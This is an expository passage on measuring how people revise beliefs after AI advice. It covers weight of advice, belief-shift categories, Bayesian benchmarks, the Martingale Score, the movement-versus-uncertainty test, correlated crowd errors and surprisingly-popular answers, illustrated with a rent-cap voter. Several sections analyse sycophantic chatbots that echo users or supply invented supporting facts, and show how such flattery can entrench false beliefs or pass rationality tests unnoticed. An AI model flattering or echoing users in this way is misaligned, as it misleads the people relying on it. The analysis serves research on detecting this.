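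When the advice is close to a person's initial estimate, a small difference in the advice can also change the weight of advice greatly. Suppose the voter is 70% sure that the rent cap does more good than harm, the chatbot puts the chance at 75%, and she moves to 85%. Her weight of advice is 15 divided by 5, or 3. Phillips and colleagues would have removed this value, because they excluded weights beyond 1.3 in either direction. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* would have cut it to 1, as if she had adopted the chatbot's 75%. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) would have kept it, since that study allowed weights of up to 5 to capture people who end up more confident than their adviser. If the chatbot had said 71%, the same move to 85% would have given a weight of 15.

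The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If the advice is 80, a move from 40 to 60 scores 0.5 whether the advice was sound or invented. In the film quiz, where the AI was nearly always wrong, a high weight would have meant only that people copied its mistakes.

### Switching sides and shifting in strength

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that still work when the AI agrees with the participant. In the preregistered experiment, 304 Americans judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%. They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side. They then read a short AI reply and answered again.

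A belief switch occurs when someone crosses the midpoint. Belief shift is the number of points someone moves toward the AI's side:

Belief shift = a × (final belief − first belief)

Here a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if the AI opposes it. If the AI supports the rent cap and the voter moves from 70% to 85%, her shift is +15. The formula doesn't use the distance between her view and the AI's, so it still works when the two agree.

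Wu and colleagues also sorted the responses into five categories. Participants sometimes misread which side the AI was on, so the table gives each category's share by the AI's actual side and by the side participants thought it took.

| Category | Example, starting from 70% | By actual side | By perceived side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | AI disagrees, person moves to 40% | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | AI agrees, person moves to 85% | 28.7% | 32.6% |
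| Weakening | AI disagrees, person moves to 60% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| No change | Person stays at 70% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | AI disagrees, person moves to 80% | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Reinforcement was the most common response, and a study that recorded only changes of side would have missed it.

The researchers varied how much detail the replies contained and how confident they sounded. Short replies gave one fact and one source, while detailed ones gave at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly").

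| Comparison | Average shift toward the AI | Switches of side |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, compared with facts | 10.9 points against 15.4 | Fewer |
| Detailed replies, compared with short ones | About 3.7 points more | More |
| Neutral tone, compared with hesitant | 15.6 points against 10.6 | More |
| Assertive tone, compared with hesitant | 13.2 points against 10.6 | No significant difference |

The AI was always right on the factual claims, although participants didn't know that, so moving toward it improved their answers. The share of right answers rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On the opinions, the researchers made the AI support the participant half the time and oppose her half the time, and the share of responses on the AI's side rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Relative to the number of responses that started on the opposite side to the AI, the net gain was about 46% for facts and 30% for opinions.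 People who changed their opinion may have been responding to a good argument, but people flipped in both directions on the same kinds of question, depending on which side the AI happened to take.

The categories therefore describe what people did but don't show whether it was sensible. If a supporter of rent caps hears only poor arguments for them and drops from 85% to 75%, her change counts as a deviation even though she may have reasoned well. Many other deviations came from misunderstandings. When participants misread the AI's side, 75% of their responses were deviations, compared with 13% otherwise. Some of the rest may be random variation, which would also add to reinforcement and weakening. The experiment can't measure this variation because it had no group that answered twice without seeing a reply.

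Average shift can also make an agreeable AI look harmless. Someone who is 90% sure can move only 10 points toward an AI that agrees with her, but 90 points toward one that disagrees. Yet moving from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while the same 9-point move from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement from another source is sometimes a good reason to become more confident. Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and two independent sources, each right 70% of the time, both support it. The first source makes the odds 7 to 3. The second multiplies them by 7/3, which gives 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

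The voter's own thinking can count as the first source and the chatbot as the second. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of hers, its agreement justifies raising her confidence from 70% to about 84%, almost exactly the 85% she reported. If it only repeats her view, she should stay at 70%.

Real chatbots probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a chatbot echoes the user with probability e, and otherwise gives an independent answer that is right with probability b. Its agreement should then multiply her odds of being right by:

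[e + (1 − e) × b] / [e + (1 − e) × (1 − b)]

With b at 70%, her justified confidence would be as follows.

| How often the chatbot echoes | After it agrees | After it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 84% | 50% |
| Half the time | 75% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 71% | 50% |
| Always | 70% | It never disagrees |

If a chatbot echoes its user, its agreement is nearly worthless as evidence that she is right, but echoing doesn't make its disagreement less informative, since a chatbot that disagrees can't have been echoing. A user who knows that her chatbot is sycophantic should therefore pay close attention on the rare occasions when it contradicts her.

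Users who don't know this can become almost certain of something false, as in Batista and Griffiths's model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar result for a chatbot that is sycophantic only some of the time. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever fact, true or invented, will most increase the user's belief in what she has just said. By the arithmetic above, if the voter treats five echoes as five independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, her confidence rises from 70% to more than 99%.

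### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average their own estimate and the advice according to how precise they think each is, a weight of advice of w means they think the advice is w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. At a weight of 0.5, people think the two are equally precise, and at the typical 0.3, they think the advice is 43% as precise. Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how precise the advice is, so researchers have designed experiments in which they know its precision.

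In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people watched moving dots for half a second and judged their direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, including one that was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant and another that expressed more confidence without being more accurate. After each final answer, participants saw the correct direction.

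For every trial, the researchers used a Bayesian model to calculate the best final answer given the information the participant had, including the participant's and adviser's records so far. People took more advice from better advisers, and advice generally made them more accurate. But they gave their own judgement and confidence too much weight, even in a second experiment where the researchers told them how accurate they and each adviser had been. Their final answers fell furthest short of the best answer when they had better advisers.

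People can also be slow to change their view of the AI itself. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. After each of ten trials per task, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

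To calculate how far each participant should move, the researchers needed to know how firmly she held her first belief. They asked what she would believe after one right answer from the AI and after one wrong answer, and from this inferred how many past observations her belief was equivalent to. For example, a belief of 70% that is equivalent to ten observations is like having seen 7 right answers out of 10. One more right answer should raise it to 8 out of 11, or 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 7 out of 11, or 64%. On average, participants moved about half as far as this rule implied.

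That average combined reports that changed with reports that didn't. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the reports hadn't changed. Across all reports, beliefs moved 0.49 points for every point the Bayesian rule recommended, but among reports that changed, they moved 0.95. The researchers call this two-step pattern the belief update gate. A report first either changes or stays the same, and it makes sense to ask how far it moved only if it changed.

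The 0.95 figure leaves out unchanged reports, which are the weakest responses, so it doesn't prove that people reason almost perfectly once they start to update. An unchanged report may also hide a small change in belief, since someone who should move from 70% to 73% may not bother to touch the slider. Still, participants whose reports never changed were wrong about the AI's accuracy by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while the others reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21.

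Unchanged reports were even more common in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026). (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever determines which message people receive.) The study's 377 participants judged the same 160 photographs that Caplin and colleagues had used, but the AI indicated only whether the person was more likely over or under 21, without giving a probability. Of 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after the recommendation, 78.6% were identical. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, only 22.1% of responses stayed the same, perhaps because the advice contained facts and arguments.

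The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under 21. That recommendation should therefore multiply a participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, if the AI's mistakes are independent of the participant's. The table compares this multiplier with what participants did after seeing the recommendation.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | Bayes' rule | Average final belief |
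|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | About 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | About 53% |
| 70% | 87% | About 70% |

People moved much too far when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and too little when they were unsure. When the AI confirmed a belief they held with more than about 62% confidence, their average confidence hardly changed, even though its agreement was good evidence. The worry about sycophantic chatbots is the opposite, that their agreement makes people more confident when it is weak evidence. People who ignore agreement alone may still respond when it comes with praise or supporting facts.

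A simpler rule matched these averages better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. Under the simpler rule, people whose belief already fits the recommendation don't change it, and everyone else moves their belief 56% of the way to 50%. But for 38% of participants, the Bayesian formula fit best of the three main models.

### When nobody knows how reliable the AI is

Each of these standards depends on an answer key.

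| Study | What people judged | How researchers knew the adviser's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Zonca and colleagues | Direction of moving dots | They designed the advisers and knew the true direction |
| Biswas and colleagues | The AI's accuracy | They fixed the accuracy and showed every correct answer |
| Kovach and colleagues | Whether someone was over 21 | They knew the true ages in all 160 photographs |

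Even knowing the true ages, Kovach and colleagues had to assume that the AI's mistakes were independent of the participant's to calculate the right response. If both tend to misjudge the same faces, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. They point out that without this assumption, almost any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, because some view of the AI's reliability would justify it. The exceptions are beliefs of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence should change.

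This problem is worse for the voter. Her move from 70% to 85% is correct if the chatbot's agreement should multiply her odds by 2.4, but she should have moved to 99% if it should multiply them by 42. She should have dropped to 60% if the chatbot agreed with people more often when they were wrong, as one of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers did. A researcher would have to count how often the chatbot is right about questions like rent caps to choose between these figures, and no one can verify its answers.

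An AI's record on questions with known answers is a poor guide to the quality of its advice on questions without them. A chatbot that calculates tax bills correctly may still give bad advice on housing policy. Yet users seem to carry their trust from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on one task implied nothing about its accuracy on another. Telling people how reliable an AI is may not help much. Kovach and colleagues gave half of their participants the AI's accuracy rates, and those participants changed their beliefs in much the same way as the rest.

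Researchers can, however, measure how often a chatbot echoes its users, because that requires no answer key. They could ask it about the rent cap many times, posing as a supporter half the time and an opponent the other half. An impartial chatbot gives both the same mix of answers, so its two rates of agreement add up to 100%. In the simple model above, the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% is the share of answers that are echoes. If a chatbot agrees with 90% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents, it echoes 70% of the time.

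This limits how much the chatbot's agreement should raise the voter's confidence. Even if its other answers were always right, agreement could multiply her odds by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise her confidence from 70% to 77%. Her 85% would then be too high, however well the chatbot understands housing.

The limit applies only to the chatbot's verdict. If the chatbot also told her something she didn't know, such as how many homes the city built after an earlier cap, that fact is separate evidence and might justify a larger rise in her confidence. A researcher would then have to judge how strongly the fact supports the cap, which is also contested, or use a test that doesn't require knowing this.

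## Testing whether belief changes are rational without knowing the answer

Under Bayes' rule, a rational person's starting belief should not predict which way she will move, however strong or weak the chatbot's arguments are. Two tests rely on this, and neither requires an answer key. One is the Martingale Score, and the other compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. However, people can pass both tests with beliefs unrelated to the truth, or fail both after reasoning perfectly.

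### Why the direction should be unpredictable

If the voter knew that a conversation tomorrow would leave her 85% sure that the cap does more good than harm, she would have reason to be 85% sure today. She can expect her confidence to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, have to cancel out.

Suppose a person is 70% sure of an answer and is about to ask an expert who is right 80% of the time. Each of them can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

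| Truth | Expert's verdict | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| More good | More good | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| More good | More harm | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| More harm | More good | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| More harm | More harm | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

The expert will say "more good" with probability 0.62, and she should then be 90.3% sure (0.56/0.62). He will say "more harm" with probability 0.38, and she should then be 36.8% sure (0.14/0.38). Weighting each posterior by its probability gives 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70, which equals her original confidence.

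The same steps work for any kind of evidence. Her posterior after a message is the chance that the claim is true and she gets that message, divided by the chance of the message. Multiplying by the chance of the message cancels the division, and adding up over every possible message leaves the total chance that the claim is true:

Expected posterior = Σ P(message) × P(true given message) = Σ P(true and message) = prior

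Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, so this rule is the martingale property of beliefs.

The property allows people to become more certain. After hearing the expert, the voter will favour one side or the other with an average confidence of 80% (0.62 × 90.3% + 0.38 × 63.2%), up from 70%, but she can't expect to become surer of the rent cap in particular. The general rise in certainty that several studies found after AI advice therefore isn't by itself evidence of bad reasoning. Researchers also can't run these tests on ratings of attitude certainty, because a reasonable person may well expect to feel surer after learning more.

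A single change of belief almost never breaks the rule. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves that any set of posteriors averaging to the prior could have come from some source of evidence. The voter's move from 70% to 85% follows the rule if the conversation was equally likely to leave her at 55%. She could also make that move in 82% of conversations, provided that she dropped to 0% in the others. Researchers therefore need many belief changes to find a violation.

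### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression. They collect the prior and posterior for many claims and fit a straight line:

Posterior − prior = a + M × prior

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If beliefs obey the martingale property, the average change is zero at every prior, so the line is flat and M is zero. A positive M means beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if the line crosses zero at 50% and M is 0.1, people who start at 90% gain 4 points on average and people who start at 10% lose 4. A negative M means beliefs drift back toward the middle, which happens when people overreact to new information.

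The slope measures only part of the property. If a chatbot raised everyone's support for rent caps by 10 points, whatever their prior beliefs, M would be zero and the shift would appear only in a. Anyone using the score to study political persuasion should report both numbers.

He and colleagues applied the score to language models, not people. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4) on three kinds of question: forecasts from the prediction websites Metaculus and Polymarket; value-laden claims from r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose members invite counter-arguments; and whether a conference should accept a research paper. In the main condition, each model wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain of thought), and another language model estimated the probability of the claim after each step.

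The researchers also tested each model with no instructions, with instructions to doubt its first opinion, and with instructions to argue only for that opinion. Across the six models, three kinds of question and three sets of instructions, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups.

| Questions | Average score, chain of thought | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden claims | 0.103 | No answers to check |
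| Paper review | 0.086 | None shown |
| Forecasts | 0.037 | Higher scores went with worse Brier scores |

These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up. With a score of 0.103 and a line that crosses zero at 50%, a belief of 60% would reach about 66% after five steps.

Oddly, all three negative scores came from paper review with instructions to argue only for the first opinion, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The reported average of 0.086 also matches the mean of just the 15 positive paper-review scores. Including the three negative scores lowers the mean to about 0.057.

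The forecasting results are the best evidence that the score reflects the quality of reasoning. In setups with a score near zero, the models' Brier scores were slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would get. In setups with a score around 0.04, they were worse than 0.25. This compares combinations of model and instructions, so it doesn't show that a particular belief is less accurate because it moved predictably. He and colleagues accept that they didn't demonstrate a link between the score and accuracy for paper review, and suggest that conference decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. Nobody could check for this link in value-laden claims, where the scores were highest.

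Instructions to doubt the first opinion made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with them and 0.075 without them. Debate seemed to help more. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

He et al. instructed the judge to give its own probability as an outside observer, so the score partly measures how the reasoning changes a reader's belief. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in a similar position, but a language model may respond to an argument quite differently from a voter. They leave using the score with people and AI together to future work, so applying it to people who have had AI advice extends their method.

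### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test whether people update rationally by comparing the movement in their beliefs with the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of a person's squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her belief, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational person's movement equals the fall in her uncertainty on average, because she should change her mind only as much as she learns.

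The proof takes a few lines. If a belief changes from p to q, then:

Movement = (q − p)²

Fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

Movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

The martingale property implies that p − q averages zero for any given p, so the whole difference also averages zero. The same holds for each later change, and therefore for their sum.

When the voter moved from 70% to 85%, her movement was 0.15², or 0.0225. Her uncertainty fell from 0.21 to 0.1275, a drop of 0.0825. She became much more certain with little movement, which could be a sign of entrenchment. But the conversation might have been equally likely to leave her at 55%.

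| Change from 70% | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| To 85% | 0.0225 | 0.0825 |
| To 55% | 0.0225 | −0.0375 |
| Average | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The two averages are equal, so her change of belief is compatible with perfect reasoning. One case can't show whether she followed the rule, because the rule covers every response the chatbot might have given and the researcher sees only one.

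A long series of beliefs from one person can sometimes show that she changed her mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational person starts at 50%, her total movement (the sum of her squared changes in belief) has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. Eleven swings between 25% and 75% would exceed that limit. But no single series can show that someone moved too little. For example, suppose a candidate will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and the odds start even. Each day without a gaffe makes victory slightly more likely, so an observer should move from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no total movement.

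A chatbot user who grows a little surer after every message could be in the same position, or the chatbot could be steadily flattering her. Researchers can't tell which from her beliefs alone, so they need to combine many cases. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. If every change were as small as the voter's, reaching that total would take about 130 conversations.

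The test also has a blind spot. The difference (2p − 1) × (p − q) is always zero when p is 50%, so a chatbot could push every undecided voter to 90% without affecting the result. What the test detects is drift toward or away from the middle, which is also what the Martingale Score detects. When each person changes her belief once and the average prior is 50%, one can be calculated from the other:

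Average movement − average fall in uncertainty = −2 × M × variance of the priors

A study that reports both has therefore not run two independent checks. The movement test is more useful when people report their beliefs many times, as forecasters do.

### What the movement test found in people

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update their forecasts at any time. Across 593,218 reported beliefs, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. The forecasters changed their minds too much for what they learned, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

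Most forecasters hadn't recorded a final belief once the outcome was known, so the researchers added the outcome as the last entry in each series. Without the outcomes, excess movement was 32%, so the finding doesn't depend on knowing the answers. Excess movement also seems to reflect lasting habits, since forecasters who had more of it in the first half of a year tended to have more in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who reported more often than average.

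An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths and told them how reliable each was. People changed their beliefs too much after signals that were right less than 64% of the time and too little after more reliable ones. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. Betting and stock-option prices similarly moved too much long before an event and too little shortly before it.

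If the same is true of AI advice, people may overreact to a chatbot's weak arguments and underreact to its strong ones. A study that pools the two could then find a score of zero even though nearly every reaction was too strong or too weak. Agreement from a chatbot that mostly echoes its users is a very weak signal, so people would tend to overrate it.

### Inexact reports

People don't report their beliefs exactly. A voter who is 70% sure might put a slider at 78% one minute and 66% the next. If her first report is too high by chance, her second will probably be lower, and it will look as if she drifted back toward the middle. For someone who updates perfectly, the measured score is then:

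Measured M = −s² / (V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the true priors and s² is the variance of the reporting errors. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for the true priors and 0.10 for the errors, a perfect updater's measured score is −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or −0.20, which looks like serious overreaction. Errors of this size can also hide real entrenchment, since a true score of 0.25 would be measured as zero.

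Reporting errors inflate the movement test as well, by 2s² for every change. In this example that is 0.02, nearly as much as the voter's entire movement. Augenblick and Rabin considered whether such errors could explain their result. They calculated that the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 when a forecaster's belief was 50%, which they think implausibly large. Participants in a short online experiment may be less careful than forecasters who chose to spend years on the task. (Rounding seems to matter less. In most of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by less than 5%.)

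Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, offer a repair that uses an earlier report. In a study of AI advice, participants could state their belief twice before the conversation and once after it:

Corrected M = Cov(third − second, first) / Cov(second, first)

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The error in the first report is unrelated to the errors in the other two, so it drops out of both covariances. Statisticians call a variable used this way an instrument. The corrected score is zero for the perfect updater above, and 0.25 for someone with a true score of 0.25. Akke and colleagues checked the method on a simulated rational agent with noisy reports. The uncorrected score was −0.035, and the corrected score was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

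The correction works only if the errors are independent. A participant who remembers and repeats her first answer makes the same error twice, so the corrected score for a perfect updater is again −0.20. Researchers could put other tasks between the two questions, or ask the second time how likely the claim is to be false.

Akke and colleagues used the corrected score on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models chose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds. The models overreacted to each new batch of results. The models that He and colleagues tested instead held on to their earlier beliefs, possibly because they received no new data while they reasoned. Independent reporting errors can't explain the positive scores of the models He and colleagues tested, because such errors lower the score.

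### When everyone hears the same fact

Even with careful reporting, rational people can fail the test when they learn the same thing. Suppose one voter is 80% sure that the cap does more good than harm and another is 20% sure. A chatbot tells both of them a true fact that is four times as likely if the cap does more good. By Bayes' rule, the first voter should rise to 94% and the second to 50%. The second voter rose more, so the Martingale Score is −0.26, although neither made a mistake. This could explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap narrowed between people who leaned opposite ways.

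Shared evidence can also produce a positive score. Suppose two voters are 90% and 50% confident that the cap does more good than harm. If they learn a fact that is four times as likely if the cap does more harm, they should drop to 69% and 20%. This leaves them further apart, with a score of 0.23.

The martingale property concerns a person's average change in belief over all the messages they might have received. A thousand users who hear the same fact have received only one of those messages, so they supply little more information about that average than one user would. Augenblick and Rabin accounted for this in their margin of error by treating forecasts about the same event as related. A study of AI advice should therefore cover many separate claims rather than rely on many users judging one claim.

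Even many claims may not be enough, because people who disagree can't all have well-calibrated priors. Liang describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, two people with different priors who are about to receive the same information each expect it to move the other toward their own current view. At most one of them can be right. Suppose again that half the voters are 80% sure of a claim and the other half are 20% sure, and that everyone hears from an expert who is right 80% of the time. The table shows how much each group's belief should change on average over the expert's possible verdicts.

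| | Voters who start at 80% | Voters who start at 20% | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the claim is true | +5 points | +21 points | −0.26 |
| If the claim is false | −21 points | −5 points | −0.26 |

The score is negative whichever side is right. It would be zero only if claims that people hold with 80% confidence were true 80% of the time, and claims they hold with 20% confidence were true 20% of the time. So when researchers pool many people's beliefs, the test works only if the priors are calibrated, which nobody can check on a contested question.

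A negative score may therefore mean that people overreacted, or that they had been overconfident and good evidence corrected them. A positive score may mean that they were entrenched, or that they had been too hesitant and rightly became surer. Kovach and colleagues didn't calculate the score for their participants, but it would almost certainly be negative, since people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Some of that movement may have been justified, because most people who did the same task in Caplin and colleagues' experiment were overconfident.

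Random assignment removes some of this ambiguity. If researchers randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot or an agreeable one, both groups should have similar priors and make similar reporting errors, so a clear difference between their scores must come from the chatbots. But that difference would show only which chatbot left people further from the middle. The chatbot with the lower score might have given better evidence, or talked people out of well-founded beliefs.

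### Flattery that passes the test

Whether researchers testing users of a sycophantic chatbot would detect entrenchment depends on what the users tell the chatbot. A numerical example based on Batista and Griffiths's model shows why.

Suppose that many users are each 70% sure that rent caps do more good than harm. Each states a view to the AI and gets one piece of evidence in reply. She believes such evidence supports the correct view 80% of the time, but it actually supports the view she stated 80% of the time, regardless of whether rent caps work. As with the expert, favourable evidence raises her confidence to 90.3% and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 36.8%.

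If users voice each view in proportion to their confidence in it, 70% say "more good" and 30% say "more harm". The share who get favourable evidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The average posterior is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368, or 0.70, so nobody can detect a violation. If all users voice the view they favour, 80% get favourable evidence, and the average posterior rises to 0.80 × 0.903 + 0.20 × 0.368, or about 0.80.

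| AI | What users tell it | Favourable evidence | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and 70% of such claims are true | Anything | 62% | 0.70 |
| Flattering | Each view as often as they believe it | 62% | 0.70 |
| Flattering | Always the view they favour | 80% | 0.80 |

The honest AI and the flattering AI in the second row produce exactly the same mix of posteriors, so the movement test can't tell them apart either. More conversation would not help, because even if the flattery continued until every user was certain, total movement would still equal the fall in uncertainty on average, just as it would if everyone had discovered the truth.

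The violation is large in the last row. If other users started at 30% and always said "more harm", they would fall to about 20% while the supporters rose to 80%, and the Martingale Score would be 0.48. This row may well be the more realistic one, since people who discuss politics with a chatbot probably tend to state their own opinion. But some will ask for the case against their own view or try out a position they half believe, and each of them brings the average closer to the undetectable case.

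Researchers can detect the hidden flattery if they also record what each user said. Under the martingale property, nothing the user already knows can predict the change in her belief, including which view she voiced. In the second row, both groups started at 70%, but users who said "more good" end up at 80% on average and those who said "more harm" end up at 48%. With an honest AI, both groups would average 70%. The comparison is reliable only if the two groups really had the same prior. A user who reports 70% but chooses to argue against the cap may be less sure than that, and her posterior would then be lower even if the AI were honest.

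### Consistent beliefs that are false

The tests compare a person's beliefs only with one another, so they can't show whether those beliefs are true. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who reasons correctly from a mistaken idea of where her evidence comes from can still pass. Someone who misses or ignores a piece of evidence can also pass, because her beliefs look like those of a rational person who never received it.

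In the extreme case, a voter who closes the chat without reading it passes these tests. If she was 90% sure before and is 90% sure afterwards, her movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. A group of people like her would have a Martingale Score of exactly zero, which is better than the score of people who read every argument and overreacted slightly. She would pass even if only half of the claims she holds with 90% confidence were true.

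Once the answers are known, researchers can detect a person who keeps her confidence fixed by ignoring advice. They add the outcomes to her series of beliefs, as Augenblick and Rabin did with forecasters. If half of her 90% claims turned out false, her average movement would be 0.41 (half of 0.1² plus half of 0.9²), while her uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.09. The two would be equal on average if her beliefs were rational. Researchers can run this check on whether rents will be lower in three years, but no outcome will settle whether a rent cap is just, so a group that refuses to listen can keep a perfect score on that question indefinitely.

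## Using a crowd's answer in place of the truth

Someone who ignores all advice can pass tests that compare her beliefs only with one another. To catch her, researchers need to compare her beliefs with something else, and other people's answers are the easiest to collect. They could ask 100 people whether the rent cap does more good than harm and treat the crowd's answer as correct. How far they can trust that answer depends largely on whether people make different mistakes or the same one, and people who consult the same AI are more likely to share a mistake.

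### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

When many people estimate a city's average rent, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their guesses cancels much of the error. But if they all rely on the same outdated article, they all guess too low, and the average is too low as well.

Statisticians measure this overlap with r, the correlation between two people's errors. If the errors of n people all have variance s², then:

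Variance of the average's error = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For independent people, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. A crowd with correlated errors is therefore only as good as a smaller crowd of independent people:

Effective number of people = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

When r is 0.1, 100 people count as 100/10.9, or about nine. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is ten here.

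| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research that found human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At those levels, even a huge crowd would be only as informative as three to ten independent people.

The formula is exact only when everyone's errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It also misses any constant error that everyone shares. If everyone overestimates every rent by $100, the correlation r is unaffected and could be zero, while the average is still $100 too high.

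Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that when voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. On a contested question, nobody can check which case applies. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous group looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong.

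A majority can still be informative when advisers disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost always right, yet at least two of them dissent in 61% of cases. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right.

### Choosing the answer that beats its prediction

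Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. For example, they ask each person whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what percentage of people will say yes. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

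When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual "yes" vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, more people say yes than the crowd predicted, so the method agrees with the majority.

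Prelec and colleagues also give a model of both questions in which everyone reasons perfectly. The table shows its results.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence ratings but different correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. Most studies of AI advice record only those two measures.

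The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. In the model, 95% of people would vote yes in the first world and 67% in the second. Nobody is completely sure which world is real, so everyone predicts a yes vote between 67% and 95%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 67%, below every prediction. The same reasoning works for any question with two answers, because under the proof's assumptions an answer always gets more votes if it is correct than if it is not.

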